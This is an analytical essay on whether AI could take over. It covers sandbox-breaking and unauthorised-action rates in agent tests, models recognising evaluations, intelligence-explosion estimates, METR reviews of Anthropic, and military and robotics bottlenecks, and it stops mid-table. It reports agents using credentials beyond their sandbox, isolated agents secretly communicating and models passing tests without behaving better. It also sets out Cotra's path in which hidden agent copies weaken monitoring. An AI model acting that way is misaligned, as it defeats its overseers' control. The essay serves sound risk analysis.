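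- 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of its 122 test runs. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents also made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki, which they used to share answers.

A narrower version of Mueller's claim has more support. The best-documented cases began in developers' or evaluators' own tests, often with safeguards off, and none caused catastrophic damage. The hundredfold drop with ChatGPT's normal software suggests that ordinary use is much safer than these tests, but not that it is perfectly safe. Companies also use agents on a far larger scale than they test them.

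### How training changes the trend

A more capable model can disobey less than its predecessor, as Anthropic's recent models show. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain what a model does. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, which is better at finding software flaws, did so in 3.1%.

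That is a thirteenfold improvement on the test, but it might be smaller in real use. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a UK government test in which a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. As models get better at recognising tests, good results on those tests become weaker evidence of how the models behave in real use.

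In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its misbehaviour then fell to about zero when it faced fictional dilemmas itself, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training models on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training them on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why.

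Training on cases like those in the test worked less well. It improved scores on that test but not on separate audits, so the models had learned to pass the test without becoming better behaved in general. For alignment, a large amount of data resembling the test can be less useful than data that teaches the reasons for good behaviour. Even good data has limits. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

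### METR's judgement of Anthropic's models

In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from its own models and concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

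The reviewers called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but did neither.

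It matters why the risk is low, because scaling most directly increases capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents carry out a million long tasks a year. They attempt something seriously harmful in one task out of 10,000, or 100 times a year, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, or one every ten years. If a more capable model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, there will be ten successes a year, even though it disobeys no more often. To return to the original risk, the company would have to make attempts 100 times rarer or stop far more of them. By comparison, the improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 was about thirteenfold, on a test that the model may have recognised.

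The argument that a model poses little risk because its capabilities are limited also depends on measuring those capabilities well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. A low risk rating for July's models therefore can't be assumed to hold for larger ones. Once its models are capable enough to do catastrophic harm, Anthropic will need stronger evidence of alignment or better safeguards to reach the same rating.

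## Could AI that improves AI overcome shortages of data and compute?

AI systems that did AI research could partly make up for shortages of data and compute by finding ways to get more ability out of what companies already have. Runaway growth would depend on each improvement speeding up research enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next one. Published estimates differ on whether this would happen. Research would still need compute for experiments and, in many fields, data that nobody has collected. By late 2026, AI had probably sped up research at Anthropic, but outsiders can't tell by how much because most of the evidence is confidential.

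### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He thought this would unquestionably lead to an "intelligence explosion".

Many takeover arguments don't need data to grow forever, because AI could help improve AI. Scaling only has to continue until AI systems are good enough at AI research. They could then look for methods that learn more from the same text or do more with the same chips. Small examples already exist. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. In *AI 2027*, AI-driven research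 takes AI from the level of the best programmers to superintelligence in nine months.

"Unquestionably" was too strong, however. A machine might design a slightly better successor, but the next improvement could be so much harder that progress slows.

### A model of the feedback loop

Researchers now often reduce the question to one number, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of useful work an AI system does with a given amount of compute, and cumulative research effort is all the research done so far to improve that efficiency.

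Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed set of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, two things change:

- The next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one did.
- The same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so any given amount of research takes half as long.

Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

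If *r* is 1.5, each doubling needs about 1.59 times as much research as the last but takes only 0.79 times as long, so growth accelerates. If the first doubling took a year, the second would take nine and a half months and the fifth less than five months. All five would take about three years and four months and make AI 32 times as efficient. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs about 2.69 times as much research as the last and takes 1.35 times as long, so growth slows. If the first doubling again took a year, the fifth would take more than three years, and all five would take almost ten.

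Taken literally, an *r* of 1.5 implies infinitely many doublings in less than five years. That can't happen, because there must be a limit to how efficiently chips can be used, and *r* would fall as methods approached it. The formula can therefore show whether an explosion would start, but not how far it would go. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

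Progress can continue even if *r* is below 1. Efficiency still rose 32-fold in the example with an *r* of 0.7, and in practice companies would also be buying more chips.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast efficiency and research effort have grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) calculates that AI systems became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed set of tasks, while the number of staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4 times a year. That gives an *r* of 1.07. The paper compares this with earlier estimates by Erdil and colleagues for chess programs, by Davidson and Houlden for computer vision, and by Ho and Whitfill for vision and language models. The last column applies the formula above to each best estimate.

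| Field | Source | Best estimate of *r* | Range | Time per doubling, relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
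| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |

Most of the best estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges lies entirely above 1. An *r* barely above 1 would also produce a very slow explosion. If *r* were 1.07 and the first doubling took a year, the doubling time would take about eleven years to halve.

The number of staff is a crude measure of research effort, because companies also gave their researchers far more compute for experiments over the same period. If some of the progress was due to that compute, effort grew faster than the number of staff, and the true *r* is lower than Tadepalli's figure.

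### Work that only people can do

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, research could go at most ten times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly. Tadepalli therefore adds a second condition, that the share of work only people can do must shrink quickly enough. Meeting this condition alone wouldn't be enough either, because an AI system that learned to do more kinds of research without becoming more efficient would just spread the same chips over more tasks.

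Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast the human share is shrinking. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully 50% of the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work.

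When Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, both conditions held in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli says the inputs are too uncertain to treat this as the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the runs. An explosion occurred in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth, so better measurements of efficiency would do the most to settle the question.

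The estimate for the human share may be too optimistic, though. It assumes that the tasks AI can't do are the long ones, but the models in Epoch AI's trial did worse at work that required judgement. A model with a longer time horizon might still miss a wrong result that a good researcher could spot in a minute.

### Whether harder ideas would stop an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad, whose criticisms of power-seeking arguments appeared earlier, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion would need rapid growth to continue for a long time, which several things tend to prevent. One is that researchers find the easy ideas first. For decades, the number of components on a computer chip doubled about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

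Ideas do get harder to find, and *r* already accounts for this. The chip industry had a high *r* even though its ideas became much harder to find. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled only about four times, which gives an *r* of about 5. Chip progress didn't explode because better chips did not by themselves produce more chip researchers. If AI researchers had returns that high, they could easily sustain an explosion, but the estimates for AI software are much lower.

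Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. Whether gains look linear depends partly on the scale used to measure them. Chess players' strength is measured in Elo points, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so linear gains in Elo points are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Intelligence has no natural unit that would settle which scale is right. *r* avoids this problem by measuring how much compute a task takes, so it doesn't show how much smarter a system would become.

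### Compute for experiments

Testing a promising idea in AI research usually requires training a model, so millions of AI systems doing research might produce ideas much faster than a company's chips could test them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes this shortage of compute for experiments from other possible shortages, including human labour, data, compute for running those systems, and compute for the final training run.

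A shortage of compute for experiments would be less serious if researchers could largely make up for it with more thinking. They can sometimes save compute by designing experiments more carefully or trying ideas on small models. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When compute is fixed, adding researchers can keep increasing output if σ is above 1, but only up to a ceiling if σ is below 1.

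The table shows how much research would get done if compute stayed fixed and only the number of researchers grew. It assumes that compute and researchers are equally important at the start, when output is 1.

| σ | Output with 10 times the researchers | Output with 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | None |

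Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which suggests that compute and researchers can easily replace each other.

But a unit of compute may be the wrong thing to count, because testing an idea at close to full size takes more compute as the best models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore made another estimate based on the number of near-full-size experiments a company could afford. The cost of each experiment had risen faster than salaries, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if researchers were of little use without them. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically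 indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

If σ is 2.58, AI could set off an explosion on a fixed set of chips, provided ideas didn't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is near zero, AI could do so only if ideas became so much easier to find as methods improved that human researchers could have caused an explosion by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

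Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the question. They rest on 27 data points, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training its models. When they calculated the price of compute differently in one check, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1.

Full-size experiments seem important to AI companies, but scaling laws let researchers predict some results from small runs, so the need for full-size ones could fall. Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version assumes that AI systems wouldn't get better than people at making such predictions. If they did, many small experiments could replace each full-size one, which would ease the bottleneck.

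### Data that nobody has collected

James Fodor, a critic of takeover scenarios, doubts that extra thinking would speed up science much. The number of papers scientists publish each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, without any obvious acceleration in scientific or economic progress. Fodor thinks many fields are held back mainly by the amount and quality of the data their instruments can collect. Like Mueller, Fodor considers Go a misleading comparison, because an AI scientist can't learn new facts about the world by playing against itself.

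AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, gives some support to both sides. It spared biologists a huge number of slow experiments, but it was trained on roughly 170,000 protein structures that biologists had determined over five decades.

AI research depends less on this kind of data than biology does, because its experiments run on computers and researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow. Fodor's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that AI would quickly transform medicine or engineering than against the claim that it would quickly improve itself.

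Models could also learn much more from existing data, since children learn to speak from far fewer words than models need. AI researchers might find methods that come closer to children's efficiency, or build more practice tasks with reliable scores. But they couldn't work out from old text how a new drug affects patients, or how a government will respond to a threat that no government has faced. So self-improvement could plausibly overcome a shortage of text, though a system would still have to wait for some kinds of knowledge about the world.

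### How much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on Anthropic's models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

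The figure of two is uncertain. It could be from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is another name for AI improving AI.) METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check that conclusion.

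Even so, the result was higher than many researchers had expected. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, suggested that research might go twice as fast once models could complete tasks that take a person six months. It expected models to reach that point in early 2028 if progress didn't slow.

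#### What a doubling would mean for researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that, for AI to double the overall pace of progress, it must speed up researchers much more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
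2. Software research needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important and σ is 1, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or between four and nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up in labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. By late 2026 it might need to be about tenfold.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold, but that match is weak support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says that this almost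 certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

If METR is right about the cause, its finding counts against the most pessimistic estimate of σ. If σ were zero, extra labour from AI would have achieved nothing unless experimental compute had also grown. But the finding doesn't show that σ is above 1, because AI may, for example, have helped people waste less compute.

Cotra also says that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, would lead to superintelligence within a year. A doubling in pace is not enough to support that, because even if *r* were 0.7, research would jump to a higher speed when AI took over much of it, then gradually slow down. To tell an explosion from a one-time jump, researchers need to see whether the pace keeps rising while compute grows at the same rate.

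#### What OpenAI expects

OpenAI's evidence is even harder to interpret because a backlog of human research and unused compute could explain much of the recent fall in its pretraining loss. Pachocki suggests that AI might bring a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, but this is a forecast that draws on what AI has already done in mathematics.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable comparison because checking a proof takes little compute. To check an idea for pretraining, a company has to train at least a small model, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. A burst of advances in pretraining is therefore most likely if methods that work on small models reliably work on large ones.

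#### What the measures may be missing

The most serious challenge to METR's conclusion comes from nostalgebraist, who suggests that Anthropic was merely late in getting the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got in 2024. If AI research had doubled the pace of improvement again, on top of OpenAI's doubling, the industry's best models should now be improving about four times as fast as they did originally, but they aren't improving that fast.

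METR partly agrees, since it attributes more of the acceleration in late 2025 to other causes. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace high since then. METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so outsiders can't properly compare the two explanations. But a gain from reinforcement learning should fade once companies can no longer increase the share of compute they devote to it, while a gain from AI's contribution to research should grow as the models improve.

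The measures also mostly cover tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that it is uncertain how well the results apply to more complicated work. Public data could understate the acceleration because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Mowshowitz reports that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for concern at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. According to Cotra, the company told investors in November that it might "imminently" reach that threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early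 warning threshold for automated research.

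## Would greater intelligence be enough to seize control?

Greater intelligence alone would not let an AI system seize control. The system would also need access to money, machines or weapons, people willing to act for it, and enough time before anyone stopped it. Critics rightly object to takeover arguments that jump straight from intelligence to power. But people might give an AI system most of what it lacked, because it would be useful to them. By December 2026, AI could break into a well-protected test network whose builders had expected it to hold out for much longer, but people still ran the armies, power stations and chip factories.

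### The omnipotence objection

The last of the three fallacies Mueller describes is omnipotence, the belief that enough intelligence would bring almost unlimited power. Some versions of the classical argument do make this mistake. They assume that a machine far ahead of everyone else would invent whatever it needs and that nobody could resist it. But real machines need chips and electricity, which are scarce.

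Physics also limits computation. Every practical computer uses energy, no signal travels faster than light, and some problems would take any computer longer than the age of the universe to solve. These limits rule out a machine that can do anything, but a takeover would require far less. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Nobody knows how to make a computer think as efficiently as a brain, but brains show that physics allows it. A data centre that efficient could do the work of 50 million experts who never slept and worked closely together, and any government would have reason to fear it.

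A system would need only enough power to overcome the resistance that people actually put up. Coup leaders usually win over part of the army and persuade the rest to stay in barracks, so they seldom have to defeat the whole army in battle.

Mueller's objection has more force against the claim that a takeover would be easy. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith argues that classic analyses rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, a system faces a harder decision, because a risky attempt appeals only to an agent that expects little from carrying on as it is, as in Tarsney's calculation. Limits on an AI system's power could therefore deter some attempts as well as defeat others.

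### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) think the word "intelligence" is used for both capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. People owe most of their power to tools. Human brains are much as they were 10,000 years ago, but people can now cure infections, fly and destroy cities. On this view, AI adds to the power of the people who use it, as earlier technologies did. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people and organisations will keep most of the control, and that a growing share of human work will be working with AI and controlling it (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

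Distinguishing capability from power is useful because test scores measure capability and reveal little about power. A model doesn't gain money or authority by proving a famous theorem. But AI agents can use tools too, and unlike a telescope, an agent with a bank account and a web browser chooses each step for itself. If power comes from tools, it matters who or what directs them.

Capability can also help a system gain power. A reader who replied to *The bullseye framework*, an essay against predictions of AI doom, listed skills that people will probably want AI to have, including strategic planning, cybersecurity, engineering, getting people to do things and running large organisations. The reader thought that taking control of humanity requires many of the same abilities as running a multinational corporation, so companies would train many of the necessary skills into AI for ordinary commercial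 reasons.

Still, someone who could run a corporation doesn't control one until its board appoints them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore rely on limiting what AI systems can do, whatever the systems' goals. Operators can audit and monitor a system, install circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong, and give it only the access its task requires. These are good measures, but they have to work against a system that looks for ways around them. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate.

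### Lee's case for a world of many AIs

The journalist Timothy B. Lee accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at almost every mental task, but he doubts that a single system would surpass everyone at everything fast enough to take over (*Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, Understanding AI, 2023).

Lee thinks the success of chess programs misled people. In chess, both players can see the whole board and the rules determine what each move does, so more computing power reliably makes a program stronger. Most other work depends at least as much on knowledge, and knowledge of one subject is a poor substitute for knowledge of another. Knowledge of French literature won't help an AI system design a rocket. Much of the most valuable knowledge is also private. Lee expects rocket companies to have the best AI for rockets, chip companies to have the best AI for chips,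 and armies and arms manufacturers to refuse to share what they know with a rogue system. He compares believers in a single dominant AI with the socialists whom the economist Friedrich Hayek criticised in 1945 for thinking that a central planner could know enough to run an economy.

New technology also takes trial and error. Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials to find a good filament for the light bulb. Bostrom told Lee, who had raised this point, that a superintelligence could choose designs that tolerate uncertainty, as Lego bricks click together without careful measurement. Lee agrees that AI could suggest better ideas, but he thinks most of the work would still require people, who would want to know what they were helping to build. It is doubtful that they would insist on knowing, because workers often make parts without knowing what they are for.

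The related Understanding AI essay *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* argues that takeover stories, like films, have fewer characters and simpler plots than real history.

Events since 2023 have partly contradicted Lee's expectations. A few companies now sell general models to customers in many industries, and data suppliers pay large sums for businesses' internal records, so some of the knowledge he expected to stay scattered is for sale. He also suspected that AI would level off near human performance on many tasks once it reached the limits of human knowledge. In mathematics it has gone well past that point, although proofs can be tested without a factory or laboratory.

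Having many AI systems might not protect people, either. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require one system to dominate the rest. If thousands of organisations used copies of the same model, the copies might all have the same unintended goal. Rival systems might expose one another's misconduct, but they might also make deals that excluded people. Lee gives a good reason to doubt that one machine will suddenly overpower everyone, but his argument is weaker against a takeover by many systems already in use throughout the economy.

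### Robots, mines and chip factories

To do without people, an AI system would have to replace the work they do. Ajeya Cotra calls AI "self-sufficient" if its population could keep growing after every human had died. Machines would have to run the power plants, mine quartz, make chips from it and repair one another. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about almost every part of this.

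| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| When AI becomes self-sufficient | More likely than not within 10 years | Less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and perhaps never |
| What holds humanoid robots back | Mainly their "brains" | Clumsy hands, high cost and frequent repairs |
| Unwritten knowledge in chip factories | Companies will train AI on it, or AI will learn by trial and error | Recovering it without the experts could take decades |
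| People needed if robots did most of the physical work | Possibly only thousands | Probably millions or more |

Lee is cautious because machines that already worked made slower progress than expected. He saw a company's small delivery robots on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. Six years later the company had grown a great deal, but its robots were still uncommon. Self-driving cars handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but the remaining 1% took far longer than people expected. However intelligent a robot is, it can't replace a worker if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out.

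The small number of robots is also an obstacle. According to Cotra, manufacturers make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, the total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. If production tripled every year, the total would reach about 100 million in nine years. Cotra's ten-year forecast therefore requires very fast growth, other machines that can do many of the tasks, or a different technology. She thinks superintelligent systems might develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

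These bottlenecks matter much more for human extinction than for a takeover. A government controls a country without mining its own ore, and an AI system in control could likewise keep people working. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society by giving orders to people wearing cameras and earpieces, at least a decade before robots could replace them affordably, but he doesn't think those people would put up with it.

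If AI systems depend on human workers, people have leverage over them, because they can stop work or cut the power. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. She would like researchers to track that number, since a system could coerce or recruit a few thousand people much more easily than tens of millions. To use their leverage, people would have to recognise a takeover while it was happening and agree to shut down systems that their own jobs depended on.

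### Why armed forces are hard to capture

Jake Steckler, who once commanded a military company with attack helicopters, makes the most detailed case that AI couldn't easily seize what he calls hard power. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, takes the recent break-ins by AI agents seriously but doubts that they will lead to the violent overthrow of governments. An AI system would have to use some combination of three routes:

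- It could take control of existing weapons, most likely drones and other systems that armed forces had already handed over to AI.
- It could build its own weapons in automated factories, or persuade people to build them.
- It could stop armed forces from fighting back, by threatening or persuading their leaders or by controlling something as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal.

Taking over existing weapons is hard because most are not computers on a network. The United States has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate its aircraft, ships and tanks, and most of these are under guard and have no internet connection. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for equipment worth about $400 million. Even AI agents with total control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled virtually none of it. Pilots still fly most "AI-enabled" drones, and crews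 have to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

Armed forces also replace equipment slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made mounted cavalry obsolete. The US nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Before AI could gain control of the arsenal, the armed forces would have to replace much of it with systems that don't yet exist.

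Military planning is changing faster than military hardware, though unevenly. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system had to draw up possible courses of action, which human planners normally do. But *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) reports little sign of a revolution in office work at the Pentagon. The introduction to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes AI as increasingly part of military systems and processes. These uses are a long way from giving AI command, because an officer can still reject an AI system's advice.

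Better analysis does not always win wars. In August 2026, Arquilla judged in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that American air power had failed against Iran even with the help of AI. This is a reason not to equate intelligence with military strength, but it is weak evidence about far more capable systems or about ways of gaining power that don't involve bombing.

Steckler's facts count most against a sudden seizure of existing weapons and less against a takeover in which armed forces don't fight back. A system wouldn't need to control a helicopter directly if the officers in charge of the aircraft obeyed orders they believed to be genuine. However, many people down the chain of command would have to go along with such orders, and other countries' armed forces would have to stand aside.

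### Cotra's path through an AI company

After investigating the Hugging Face incident, Cotra described a path to takeover that leaves armed forces until last:

1. AI agents set up hidden copies of themselves that keep running inside an AI company.
2. They weaken the monitoring and security that might expose them.
3. They bring newer and more capable models into the group and try to make those models loyal to it.
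4. As the company hands more of its work to AI, the group gains control of the company's operations and of how it develops future models.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models, which makes it possible to seize hard power.

The early steps avoid most of the obstacles that Lee and Steckler describe. An AI company keeps its models, monitoring software and research on computers, and its staff already rely on AI agents for much of their work. The hidden group wouldn't need robots, because people would keep building data centres and paying the electricity bills. The group could gain more capable members whenever the company trained a new model.

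But each step also gives people a chance to notice. Somebody may detect the computing power that hidden copies use, and a new model might report the group instead of joining it. The agents in July made little effort to hide from people, so the incident doesn't show how well they could have hidden. Cotra expected agents to become capable of the first step within about six months. Her later steps are plausible, but less testing supports them.

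Steckler objects mainly to the last step, by which point Cotra says governments and armed forces may fully depend on AI. He thinks they will adopt it too slowly. If AI improved itself very quickly, armed forces would have little time to become dependent on it. If progress were slower, they might become dependent, but people would also have longer to discover a hidden group. Cotra's path is most plausible if the group takes control of the AI company early and nobody finds out during the years governments spend adopting the company's products.

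### Power that people hand over

AI systems could also gain power without any hidden group. A manager might start by asking an AI system for advice, then let it make decisions subject to approval, and eventually approve almost everything without reading it. Each change could be sensible, since the system may do the work better and more cheaply, and a company that refuses to use it may lose customers to one that does. The staff gradually forget how to do the work themselves, and going back becomes harder every year, even though nobody decided to hand over control.

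Human approval becomes a weaker safeguard when an AI system makes more decisions than people can check. Suppose a system makes 2,000 decisions a day and a reviewer can check 20 of them. If one decision a day is seriously harmful and looks no different from the rest, the reviewer will take about 100 days on average to find one. Another AI system could check all 2,000, but if it is a copy of the same model, it may overlook the same problems or have the same reasons to hide them.

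Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that delegating work isn't the same as losing control, since employers delegate to staff all the time and can dismiss anyone who abuses their trust. This is a good answer as long as dismissal remains possible. An organisation could test this by switching off its AI systems for a week and seeing whether it could still do its essential work. A ministry that passed would have kept control over its AI in an important sense, even if it normally used AI for nearly everything.

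If AI systems keep doing what people ask, the outcome is a passive loss of control rather than a takeover. But a society that had already stopped making its own decisions would be much easier for an AI system with unintended goals to take over. Slow, old-fashioned institutions such as armed forces offer some protection against this, but it means going without some of AI's benefits.

### Whether unlikely steps compound

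Steckler admits that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but thinks the "compounding unlikelihood" of overcoming all of them makes the worst scenarios improbable. The arithmetic is sound if the steps are independent. Five steps with a 50% chance each have about a 3% chance of all happening. But if each has a 90% chance, the result is about 59%, so you can infer little from the number of steps without knowing how likely each one is.

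The answer also depends on whether there are several possible routes, and on whether a shared cause makes all the steps more or less likely together. A system clever enough to deceive an AI company's security team would probably also be good at deceiving a ministry, and a society that delegated carelessly would probably do so at every stage. The table assumes five steps per route. The last row assumes a 50% chance that every step on every route is 90% likely, and a 50% chance that every step is only 10% likely.

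| Chance of each step | One route | Three routes |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, all independent | 3% | 9% |
| 90%, all independent | 59% | 93% |
| 90% or 10%, depending on a shared cause | 30% | 47% |

Each step has a 50% chance on average in both the first and last rows, but the shared cause makes success on a single route about nine times as likely. It also makes extra routes less useful, because whatever blocks one route tends to block the others.

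People's reactions to one step of a takeover could make every later step harder, which would support Steckler's argument. He points out that physical obstacles would take a long time to overcome, and that the world would meanwhile become more alert to the danger. After a failed attempt, for example, companies might improve their monitoring and armies might keep AI away from their weapons. But people would have to stay alert for a long time. If the chance of a takeover were only 2% a year, it would add up to about 33% over 20 years.

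The same arithmetic makes it hard to justify confidence that a takeover will happen. To be 90% sure of five independent steps, you would have to be about 98% sure of each. Such confidence makes sense only if a system is so capable that nearly every step is easy, or has so many routes that blocking a few wouldn't matter. Carlsmith identified this assumption in the classic arguments.

### What the hacking tests showed

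Hacking is among the easiest to test of the skills that could help an AI system gain power. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

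The results came out on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
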